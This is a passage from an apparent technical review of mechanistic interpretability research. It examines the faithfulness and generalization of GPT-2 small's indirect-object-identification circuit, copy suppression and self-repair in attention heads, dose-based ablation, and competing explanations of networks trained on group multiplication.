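In terms of Miller and colleagues' six choices, the swap inserts activations into the chosen set, while the faithfulness test ablates everything outside it. A small set can pass the swap test by controlling a decision that other components carry out, but it passes the faithfulness test only if it can do the task without the other heads. The swap therefore provides little evidence about faithfulness, but it supports the role Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had already reversed the model's preference by patching all four heads with altered signals, and the new experiment reversed it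 with three of them, on newly written templates and a longer list of names.

The minimum number of heads depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small's best three heads exceed the 90% threshold by half a percentage point. At 91%, the smallest sufficient set among the 14 candidates would have four heads. The five Stanford models of the same size each need two heads at 90%, but two of those models would need three at 91%.

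The pairs in the Stanford models all combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the exact labels cannot be compared across models. GPT-2 small differs from the Stanford models in its training text and attention scaling as well as its seed.

Ten training runs of Pythia-160m give a cleaner comparison, because they share one recipe and differ only in their random seeds. All ten models end up between 91% and 99% accurate on the IOI task. At the 90% threshold, two models need one head, four need two and three need three. In the tenth, no pair is enough, and the smallest set the search found has five heads. The number can also change within a run. The tenth model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

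Models that behave alike can therefore split the decision among their heads differently, so the number of heads counted in one model does not predict the number in another. Small samples of prompts add to the uncertainty. In the six GPT-2 models, when the best set's true score was half a point below the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts placed at least one set above the threshold 38% of the time.

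### What still stands of the sufficiency claim

Wang and colleagues claimed that their 26 heads are enough to do most of the IOI task, and a limited version of that claim holds up. If the MLPs keep running and the other heads' outputs are fixed at their averages over the reference prompts, the 26 heads preserve most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name. Using more reference prompts raises the score, and random circuits score lower even when they are far larger.

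The 87% figure applies to one combination of settings and is not a property of the circuit itself. The more detailed claim, that the specific connections Wang and colleagues drew are enough at the positions they gave, has even less support. The test that best fits this claim gives a score close to 150%, which means that the connections may be enough to get the right answer, but they make it more likely than the full GPT-2 small model does.

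## How the circuit behaves on prompts it was not built from

Several rules give the right name on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, so success on those prompts can't show which rule GPT-2 small follows. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the model and the circuit on prompts where the rules give different answers.

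### Prompts that repeat both names

They kept the original format and added two variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, named for how often the indirect object appears. With "park" as the place, one prompt of each kind reads:

- Original: When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to
- DoubleIO: When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to
- TripleIO: When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench. John gave a drink to

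The right answer is "Mary" on all three prompts. On the original prompt, the claimed algorithm discards the repeated "John" and outputs "Mary". On DoubleIO, each name appears twice, so the algorithm discards both and has nothing to output. The same happens on TripleIO, where "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

For TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues predict that the circuit will answer "John". This prediction follows from a slightly different rule, which suppresses only the most frequent name. The table compares these two rules with a third that also fits the original prompts.

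| Rule | Original | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard every repeated name | Mary | nothing left | nothing left |
| Discard the most frequent name | Mary | tie | John |
| Discard the name mentioned last | Mary | Mary | Mary |

They ran the full model and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, with mean ablation outside the circuit.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
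|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

On average, the model still prefers "Mary" on both variants, but the preference weakens. None of the three rules predicts this, because the first two give no reason to prefer "Mary" once her name repeats, and the last gives no reason for the preference to weaken. The circuit's preference hardly changes, so on TripleIO it is more than two and a half times the model's.

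Nainani and colleagues say that the model ranks the right name higher on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. They appear to have converted the average logit difference into a probability, since $1/(1+e^{-2.118})\approx0.89$, rather than counted prompts. The two methods give different results on the original prompts, where Wang and colleagues' average logit difference of 3.56 converts to 97%, but they counted 99.3% of prompts on which the model ranked the right name higher.

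In Wang and colleagues' own test, adding only one sentence that repeated "Mary" lowered the logit difference by more, from 3.55 to 1.23. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on the prompts' wording. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64.

### Why the isolated circuit does so well

The circuit succeeds because of how the test isolates it. Nainani and colleagues call the mechanism S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John".

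In the full model, the duplicate token and induction heads can respond at both the second "Mary" and the second "John", since both names have occurred before. The S-inhibition heads then receive conflicting signals. On a DoubleIO prompt, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Wang and colleagues had also seen S-inhibition heads attend to both places on their adversarial prompts, and noted that their analysis did not cover this behavior.

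The published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because that was the only repeated name in the original prompts. Everywhere else, the test replaces these heads' outputs with averages, which removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the one for "John". Head 8.6 then attends mostly to the second "John", the name movers avoid "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary". In effect, the choice of where to keep these heads determines which name the circuit avoids, so the isolated circuit behaves as if it followed the last rule in the table.

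The attention measurements support this account. In the isolated circuit, most heads attend to their usual positions almost as much on the variants as on the original prompts, with differences typically no larger than 0.05. Head 8.6 is the main exception. Nainani and colleagues also trace the effect through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 and duplicate token head 3.0. In the full model, several heads change more, particularly the name movers.

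S2 Hacking depends entirely on the ablation. Nainani and colleagues describe it as a by-product of the test and "not actually how the full model solves the task". If the test also kept the duplicate token heads running at the second "Mary", the conflicting signal would get through, and the circuit's advantage over the model should shrink. S2 Hacking can't arise on the original prompts, because only one name repeats, so no one could have detected it from the 87% faithfulness score.

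### The same heads with more connections

Nainani and colleagues next searched for new circuits on the two variants. Both circuits contained all 26 of the original heads and added only connections from extra tokens. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The added connections supply information that the test of the original circuit had removed.

They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, although it is less surprising that GPT-2 small kept using the same heads when each variant only inserts a sentence or two into an original prompt. The conclusion doesn't fit the circuit as published, because the model lost much of its preference for "Mary" on these variants and the circuit did not.

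The same head can also serve different algorithms, because it can receive different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such differences among ordinary IOI prompts. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. For each head, they identified which outputs of earlier components made it attend where it did, without patching in activations from other prompts.

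GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups, according to whether the opening clause named the indirect object first or second. Which of the 15 sentence templates a prompt used made little difference. Pythia-160m's circuits instead fell into many smaller groups according to the prompts' wording.

In GPT-2 small, the two groups of prompts share many signals, but the signals that reach name mover head 9.9 differ greatly between them. When "Mary" comes second in the opening clause, four heads add a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair" to her name, and head 9.9 responds to it. When "Mary" comes first, that signal would pick out "John", and head 9.9 instead responds to more general signals about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

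This result is partly consistent with the work of Wang and colleagues, who found that the position signal in the S-inhibition heads reverses when the first two names swap places. The signal should therefore differ between the two groups. Franco and colleagues give a more specific account of what it might contain. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reached a similar result with sparse autoencoder features, which closely matched the published classes of heads but also revealed subtle differences between the two name orders.

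There is also evidence that circuits for different prompts share a common core. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared the circuits found for several rewordings of one IOI prompt with a circuit based on averages over 1,000 prompts. Each circuit was limited to 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. Circuits also vary between templates outside IOI: *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two distinct groups of circuits in GPT-2 small for subject–verb agreement, depending on the template.

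### Failures when any word can be the answer

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts built from four templates, 29 names, eight objects and eight places. The model succeeded on 239 (79.7%). They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations at the input to layer 8 between successful and failed prompts.

Of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, 146 differed reliably between the two groups. The feature that differed most had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys and was almost inactive unless the object in the prompt was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

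It would be easy to conclude that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts its choice of name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered that explanation and ran three checks on it:

- They removed the feature from the residual stream on the 45 prompts. The number of correct answers went from three to two, when it should have risen if the feature caused the failures.
- They trained a classifier to predict failure from the raw activations. It did as well as one that used the 100 best features (0.929 against 0.927, where 0.5 is chance), so the autoencoder added no predictive power.
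- They repeated the study with five random seeds. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but the cryptographic feature came top in only one run.

The evidence therefore strongly supports an effect of the object, but it doesn't establish that one feature explains that effect. Removing a single feature at one layer can't rule out a cause at an earlier layer or one spread over several features.

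The 79.7% is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 99.3% because the two tests define success differently. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right name scored higher than the wrong one. In the audit, the model generated text, and a prompt counted as a success only if the first word was the right name. Suppose the right name is "Mary" and GPT-2 small gives "the" a probability of 45%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%. "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John", which is about the average margin on the original prompts, but the first word is "the", so the audit result is a failure.

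This probably explains many of the failures with "the keys", since "gave the keys to" could easily continue with "the". The audit doesn't report what the model wrote instead of the right name, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the outputs, so anyone could count the failures where it wrote the wrong name. There are probably few, because when *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compared only the two names, GPT-2 small erred on 884 of 100,000 prompts. At that rate, it would make about three errors in 300 instead of 61.

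Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the earlier paper gives no such accuracy figure. It reports an average probability of only 49% for the right name. The prompts also differ. Only one of the 15 original templates puts "the" before the object at the end of the sentence, and most of the others that end with an object use "a".

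Most of the audit's failures therefore probably fall outside the claim about the circuit, which concerns the choice between two names, not whether a name comes next. But the object can also affect that choice. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* examined 137 prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name and the published circuit reproduces that error only after the researchers restore some omitted heads. The researchers replaced the object with "snack" in the information that the restored heads read from the object's position, so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". The expanded circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement.

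The object being given, such as a bone or a snack, sometimes alters the signal that steers the name movers, even on prompts in the original format. The three-step algorithm does not use the object, so it would give the same answer for either one. Errors linked to the object occur on fewer than 1% of prompts.

### Misdescribed, or correct for a narrow set of prompts

On the narrow reading, Nainani and colleagues found where a correct description stops applying. The argument for this reading is that Wang and colleagues studied one prompt format, and on that format the algorithm nearly always gives the same answer as the model. They also reported the problem with repeated names themselves.

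But an algorithm should predict the model's behavior on new inputs, and Wang and colleagues used theirs this way when they designed prompts to fool the model. Their prediction was only half right, because repeating "Mary" caused errors but did not remove the model's preference for that name. Limiting the description to a narrower range of prompts can't fully repair it either, because the object has an influence even on prompts in the original format. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) also found that the circuit's output differs from the model's on a significant fraction of ordinary prompts from the task.

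The step that discards repeated names most needs correction. The heads reduce attention to a name by varying amounts rather than removing it. If they inhibit both names, but "John" more, the model should still prefer "Mary", though less strongly each time her name repeats. That fits the fall from 3.48 to 2.12 to 1.23, and the slight rise when "John" appears a third time. But this explanation came after the results and would need its own test, such as predicting the logit difference for a new arrangement of names before running the model.

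## Heads that oppose the answer and heads that seem to take over

Two kinds of head in the IOI circuit are not part of its three-step algorithm. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, lower the logit for the correct name. Eight backup heads seem to copy names only when an experimenter has ablated the name movers. It is unclear why training would produce either kind. Lowering the correct name's logit should make the model worse, and nobody ablates heads in ordinary use, so backup heads should serve no purpose.

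### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI prompts. They found that it has one main job, which the phrase "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which has already appeared.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because that is the word the model is currently predicting.
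3. The head lowers the logit for "love", so other words, including "war", become more probable.

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In another example, the text begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the next word is "passwords". The head lowers the score for a second "Adobe". Words that have appeared once tend to reappear, so predicting a repeat is reasonable, but the early layers predict repeats too strongly. The head reduces this excess and improves the model's predictions on average.

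On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence. Head 10.7 attends to that name and lowers its logit, as it does with "love", but here the copied word is the right answer.

Part of the evidence comes from the weights alone, without any prompts, so it can't be a quirk of the IOI templates. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting one particular token. For 95.7% of tokens, it would attend most to that same token.

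To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything else. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted as the next word. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared this partial ablation with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the output:

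$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. The share was 76.9%, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions most affected by removing the head.

The partial ablation keeps the head's real attention weights, so it tests whether copy suppression describes what the head writes, but not whether anyone can predict how strongly the head will act on a given text. McDougall and colleagues say they do not explain precisely when or how much the head suppresses.

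Their result shows that the original label, "negative name mover", describes a general copy suppressor's behavior on a task where the copied word is a name and happens to be correct. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying is also the right strategy, head 10.7 opposes the correct continuation more than any other head in the model.

Why such a head forms is less clear. Wang and colleagues had guessed that it makes the model hedge. In support of this, removing the head's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect, and that the head may form to correct naive copying by earlier layers. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly sets activations to zero during training, so the behaviour doesn't depend on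 dropout.

### Compensation without a replacement

Copy suppression also helps explain why the logit difference hardly fell when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. Once no component predicts "Mary", head 10.7 stops suppressing it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the arithmetic. Suppose that one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The model appears to have repaired $0.7x$ of the damage, although no component has taken over the first one's function.

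McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the compensation on IOI has this cause. For every head $c$ after the name movers, they measured its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A head's share of the compensation is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less to it. Ablating the name movers reverses both shifts, so the negative heads subtract less and the backup heads add more.

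It is still uncertain what makes the backup heads attend elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues removed the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit for "Mary", from the later heads' input. Most backup heads behaved much as before, so some other part of the output must matter.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same compensation, known as self-repair, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as the part of a head's direct effect that remains in the output after the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely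 to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

One cause they found is LayerNorm, the step in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before converting it into logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including whatever other components wrote in favour of the right token. No other head or neuron has to change, so even a head in the last layer, with nothing after it, can seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

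They traced another part to small groups of neurons that subtract from a head's prediction and subtract less when the head is removed. This works like copy suppression, but the neurons involved differ from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether backup heads are really backups. On ordinary text, some of them copy names while the name movers are intact. This suggests that several heads can respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest of them usually copies the name and removes the signal. Ablating the early heads would leave the signal for later ones. On this account, the later heads are doing their normal work, but have little to do on IOI prompts when the early heads are intact. The idea doesn't extend to every head, since they saw no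 sign of self-repair for previous token or induction heads.

The balance between these causes differs across models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the name. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting loss, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from the net response of other heads and MLPs, and the rest from normalization. The copy suppression share is about a third, close to the 39% for GPT-2 small.

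The share varies between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The model with 410 million parameters recovered slightly more than that, while the one with 12 billion lost 0.38. The smaller model's copy suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the right answer, compared with 0.2 in the larger one. Removing suppression can restore only as much as the heads were subtracting, so the larger model had little to gain.

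### Varying the signal instead of deleting it

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair does have a single explanation and that deletion experiments have hidden it. An ablation compares only two states, with the signal and without it, so it can't show whether a later component switched on when the signal was removed or had been responding to the signal's strength all along.

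They therefore vary the strength. Take two prompts that differ in which answer is right, such as an IOI sentence and the same sentence with the two names exchanged. If an upstream component has activation $a$ on the first and $a'$ on the second, they run the first prompt with the activation set to

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a).$$

The dose $\lambda$ is $+1$ in the intact model. At 0, the activation is halfway between the two prompts and favours neither answer. At $-1$, the activation has its value from the other prompt and favours the wrong answer.

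At each dose, they measure the contribution $E$ of a later component. This is the amount by which the right answer's lead shrinks when they replace that component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the upstream signal has a matching dose. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. Their proposed law is a straight line:

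$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the upstream signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is the component's response to that signal. Ahmad and his co-authors call a component with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, because it opposes the answer more strongly as the upstream signal for the answer grows.

As a made-up example, let $\text{own}=0.4$ and $\gamma=-0.4$. The table compares this counterweight with a true spare, which does nothing until the signal is gone.

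| Dose $\lambda$ | $+1$ (intact) | $+\tfrac12$ | $0$ (neutral) | $-\tfrac12$ | $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, $E=0.4-0.4\lambda$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Spare that switches on at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The intermediate doses distinguish the two components, because the counterweight already contributes 0.2 when half of the signal remains. An experimenter who deletes the signal sees roughly the columns for $+1$ and 0, where the components are identical and both look like dormant heads that became active.

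In the intact model, the counterweight contributes zero only because its two terms cancel, at $0.4-0.4$. Deleting the signal removes the negative term and leaves the positive one. The component does compensate in the sense that it helps more after the deletion, but a linear response rules out a threshold at which it switches on when something fails.

Ahmad and his co-authors developed the method on a task in which four language models larger than GPT-2 small judge statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They then applied the method to GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where other researchers had chosen the task and most of the heads.

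### What the dose test found on IOI

They varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, on 300 pairs of prompts at each dose. A change in layer 9 can reach the ten heads of interest in layers 10 and 11. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at $-0.886$, seven times the next largest. This is what copy suppression predicts, since that head should subtract more as the name movers predict more strongly.

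Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (June 2026) made an independent comparison in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They patched each head with its activation from a prompt about three unrelated names and recorded how much the logit difference fell, both with the three name movers intact and with all three ablated. The effect of a head with a negative slope should rise after the ablation.

| Head | Original class | Slope $\gamma$ | Change in effect after ablating the name movers |
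|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | $-0.886$ | $+1.52$ |
| 11.2 | Backup | $-0.127$ | $+0.60$ |
| 10.2 | Backup | $-0.084$ | $+0.26$ |
| 11.9 | Backup | $-0.018$ | $+0.07$ |
| 10.10 | Backup | $-0.018$ | 0.02 or less in size |
| 10.6 | Backup | $-0.012$, not clearly different from 0 | $+0.10$ |
| 10.1 | Backup | $-0.004$, not clearly different from 0 | 0.02 or less in size |

The two methods rank the heads in nearly the same order, which is good evidence that the slopes measure something real. The other two heads that followed the law were 11.6 and 10.0, a name mover outside the pair whose signal the team varied. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists 11.6 as a backup head, but 11.6 isn't among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues published.

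The table also shows that the backup heads are a mixed group. Head 11.2 works against the right answer when the name movers are intact and supports it once they are ablated. Head 10.2 goes from contributing almost nothing to a fair amount. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly change, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same for 9.0, which the dose experiment couldn't test. Those three are among the four backup heads that behave most like ordinary name movers. They were probably labeled backup heads because Wang and colleagues chose heads by their effect after the ablation, without requiring that the effect had grown.

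The backup heads as a group were already active before the name movers were removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that their combined direct contribution was 0.57 in the intact model, where the right name's lead was 2.57. After the removal of all three name movers, the contribution rose to 1.68 and the lead fell only to 2.29. The contribution rose in steps as the name movers were progressively removed, which fits a graded response better than a single switch. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the rise does affect the outcome. The study still describes these heads as dormant, but that term fits head 10.2 far better than the group as a whole.

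Three of the ten reachable heads did not follow the law. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes within two standard errors of zero, so they showed no clear response to explain. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, responded along a curve that fell and then rose. Ahmad and his co-authors suspected that it receives most of the signal through 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When they controlled 10.7 together with the two name movers, a line explained 97% of the variation for 11.10, up from 41%, while the slopes of the other heads they could compare changed much less. This convincingly accounts for the exception, but it also means that the law can fail for a head whenever an intermediate head is not controlled.

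The linear law holds only for doses between $-1$ and $+1$. Beyond full reversal the responses level off, and four of the ten heads had deviated from the law by a dose of $-3$. Replacing head 9.6 with its average activation, an ordinary ablation, corresponds to a dose near 0 for the typical pair of prompts, but for 40% of pairs the dose falls outside the range where the law holds. The law therefore doesn't describe all the ablations it is meant to explain.

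Even inside the range, the evidence favours a smooth response over an exactly straight one. The team fitted its lines to doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$ and predicted the results at $\pm\tfrac12$. The predictions were good, but almost any smooth curve would do well at doses between the fitted ones. On the true-or-false task, a quadratic predicted the held-out results considerably better than the line did.

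The count of seven heads also depends somewhat on how the analysis is done. With another reasonable choice of reference, all ten reachable heads passed the test for a nonzero slope. Without the intact model's data, two of them failed, and one head that the signal cannot reach passed. The negative direction of the slopes is more secure than the count, since all ten estimates were below zero.

These results weaken the view that backup heads stay inactive until another head fails, but they don't establish that self-repair has one cause. A line describes how a component's contribution changes with the signal, and different mechanisms could produce the same line. Head 10.7 and a backup head both have negative slopes, but head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and so subtracts less, while the backup head attends to "Mary" more and so adds more. The role of LayerNorm is also unsettled. Ahmad and his co-authors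 found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked on the true-or-false task, far below the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. Both figures may be right for their own interventions, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing it does.

### A previous-token head on ordinary text

Researchers made the label for head 10.7 broader and more exact once they looked beyond IOI prompts. Another label from an IOI circuit held up less well. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments on the heads of a known circuit and proposes a role for each. They scored it by comparing its answers with the roles human researchers had published.

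*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then examined 150 examples from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

That is far more often than a head would pick the previous token by chance in all but very short passages, so the label reflects a real tendency. But it describes the head's general behavior poorly, because some other token came first in the remaining 58%. The label may still be right for IOI prompts, where it was originally applied.

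The 42% is not directly comparable with the figures for copy suppression. When McDougall and colleagues checked individual predictions, they sampled from the 5% on which head 10.7 had the largest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted their description. Haklay and colleagues counted attention whether or not the head affected the output. A head must attend somewhere even when it contributes nothing, so a fairer test of head 2.6 would give more weight to the positions where ablating it changes the prediction.

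A similar problem appeared in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The published account describes a large group of heads as fetching the value that belongs to the right object. The agent and a simpler one-pass system both found several heads in that group that did not consistently behave as described. Researchers also use such labels to grade automated systems, so an agent that correctly reported the mixed behaviour of head 2.6 would have lost marks.

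## Competing explanations of networks trained on group multiplication

Two teams studied the same kind of small network, trained on group multiplication, and came to different conclusions about how it works. A third team then found that each had described part of the mechanism. The first two teams disagreed even though these networks should be easier to explain than GPT-2 small. Researchers have no complete description of GPT-2 small's task to compare a proposed circuit with, whereas mathematicians fully understand group multiplication and anyone can test a network on every possible input.

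### The task

A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the set. The permutations of three objects form a small group. The label 231 denotes the permutation that moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in position 2 to position 3, and the one in position 3 to position 1. The group's six elements are 123 (which moves nothing), the swaps 213, 132 and 321, and the rotations 231 and 312.

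The product $ab$ means doing $b$ and then $a$. If $a=213$ and $b=132$, the object in position 1 stays there under $b$ and moves to position 2 under $a$. Following the other two objects in the same way gives $ab=231$. The opposite order gives $ba=312$.

The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols and must output $ab$. Most of the experiments used the group $S_5$, the permutations of five objects, which has 120 elements and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron in it computes

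$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[L(a)+R(b)\big],$$

where $L$ and $R$ assign a number to every group element. The neuron multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate answer $c$ and adds it to that candidate's logit.

### What the later teams reused

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, gave the original explanation and released their code with a demonstration notebook. The later teams used the published method to train new networks. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up with their own code and trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 on $S_5$. Wu's team kept the task and architecture but changed the training settings, and found that this made no significant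 difference to the finished networks.

The multiplication table is the same for everyone, but neither later team reports examining the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, so the dispute is closer to replication than to a reanalysis of released material. Differences between the teams' networks are unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed, since Wu and colleagues found the patterns reported by both earlier teams in all of their own networks.

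### Matrices and traces

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns group elements into matrices. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation $a$ of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2-by-2 matrix $\rho(a)$ can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the product, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$.

A matrix's trace is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. Here it is 2 for the permutation that moves nothing, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation. The proposed algorithm scores each candidate by

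$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. If $c=ab$, then $abc^{-1}$ moves nothing and the trace takes its largest value.

A system of matrices like this is a representation of the group. An irreducible representation, or irrep, cannot be split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has seven irreps. The sign irrep assigns each permutation a single number, $+1$ if it is made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ otherwise. The standard irrep uses 4-by-4 matrices and extends the triangle example to five objects.

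Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence from one network trained on $S_5$:

- The logits correlated with the traces of the sign irrep (0.509) and the standard irrep (0.767), and with no others. Together the two explained 84.8% of the variance.
- The same two irreps accounted for practically all of the variation in the input vectors and about 94% of that in the output weights.
- Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign irrep, 119 to the standard irrep, and 2 never fired. The entries of $\rho(ab)$ were recoverable from the activations as weighted sums.
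- Ablating the standard irrep's $\rho(ab)$ directions raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing. Ablating the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ alone changed nothing.

They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups, but did not work out how ReLU neurons, which can only add and clip, multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. They were also puzzled that, over 50 training runs, networks learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign irrep, which is the same size.

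### Cosets

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as $H=\{123,132\}$, the permutations of three objects that keep the object in position 1 where it is. Multiplying every element of $H$ on the left by a fixed element $g$ gives a left coset, $gH$. The left cosets of $H$ are $\{123,132\}$, $\{213,231\}$ and $\{321,312\}$, which group the permutations by where they move the object in position 1. Multiplying on the right gives right cosets, which group the permutations by which object they move to a given position.

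Stander and colleagues found that most neurons respond only to the coset an input belongs to. A three-object version of their example shows how this helps. Let $L(a)$ be 2, 0 or −2 depending on whether $a$ moves the object in position 1, 2 or 3 to position 3. Let $R(b)$ be −2, 0 or 2 depending on whether $b$ moves the object in position 1 to position 1, 2 or 3. The table gives $L(a)+R(b)$.

| | $b$ moves 1 to 1 | $b$ moves 1 to 2 | $b$ moves 1 to 3 |
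|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ moves 1 to 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $a$ moves 2 to 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| $a$ moves 3 to 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum that the neuron receives as input is zero exactly when $ab$ moves the object in position 1 to position 3. If the neuron fires, $ab$ does not make this move, and the output weights lower the logits of the permutations that do. ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with reversed signs has to cover those cases. Enough such neurons for other pairs of positions will lower the logits of all but one permutation.

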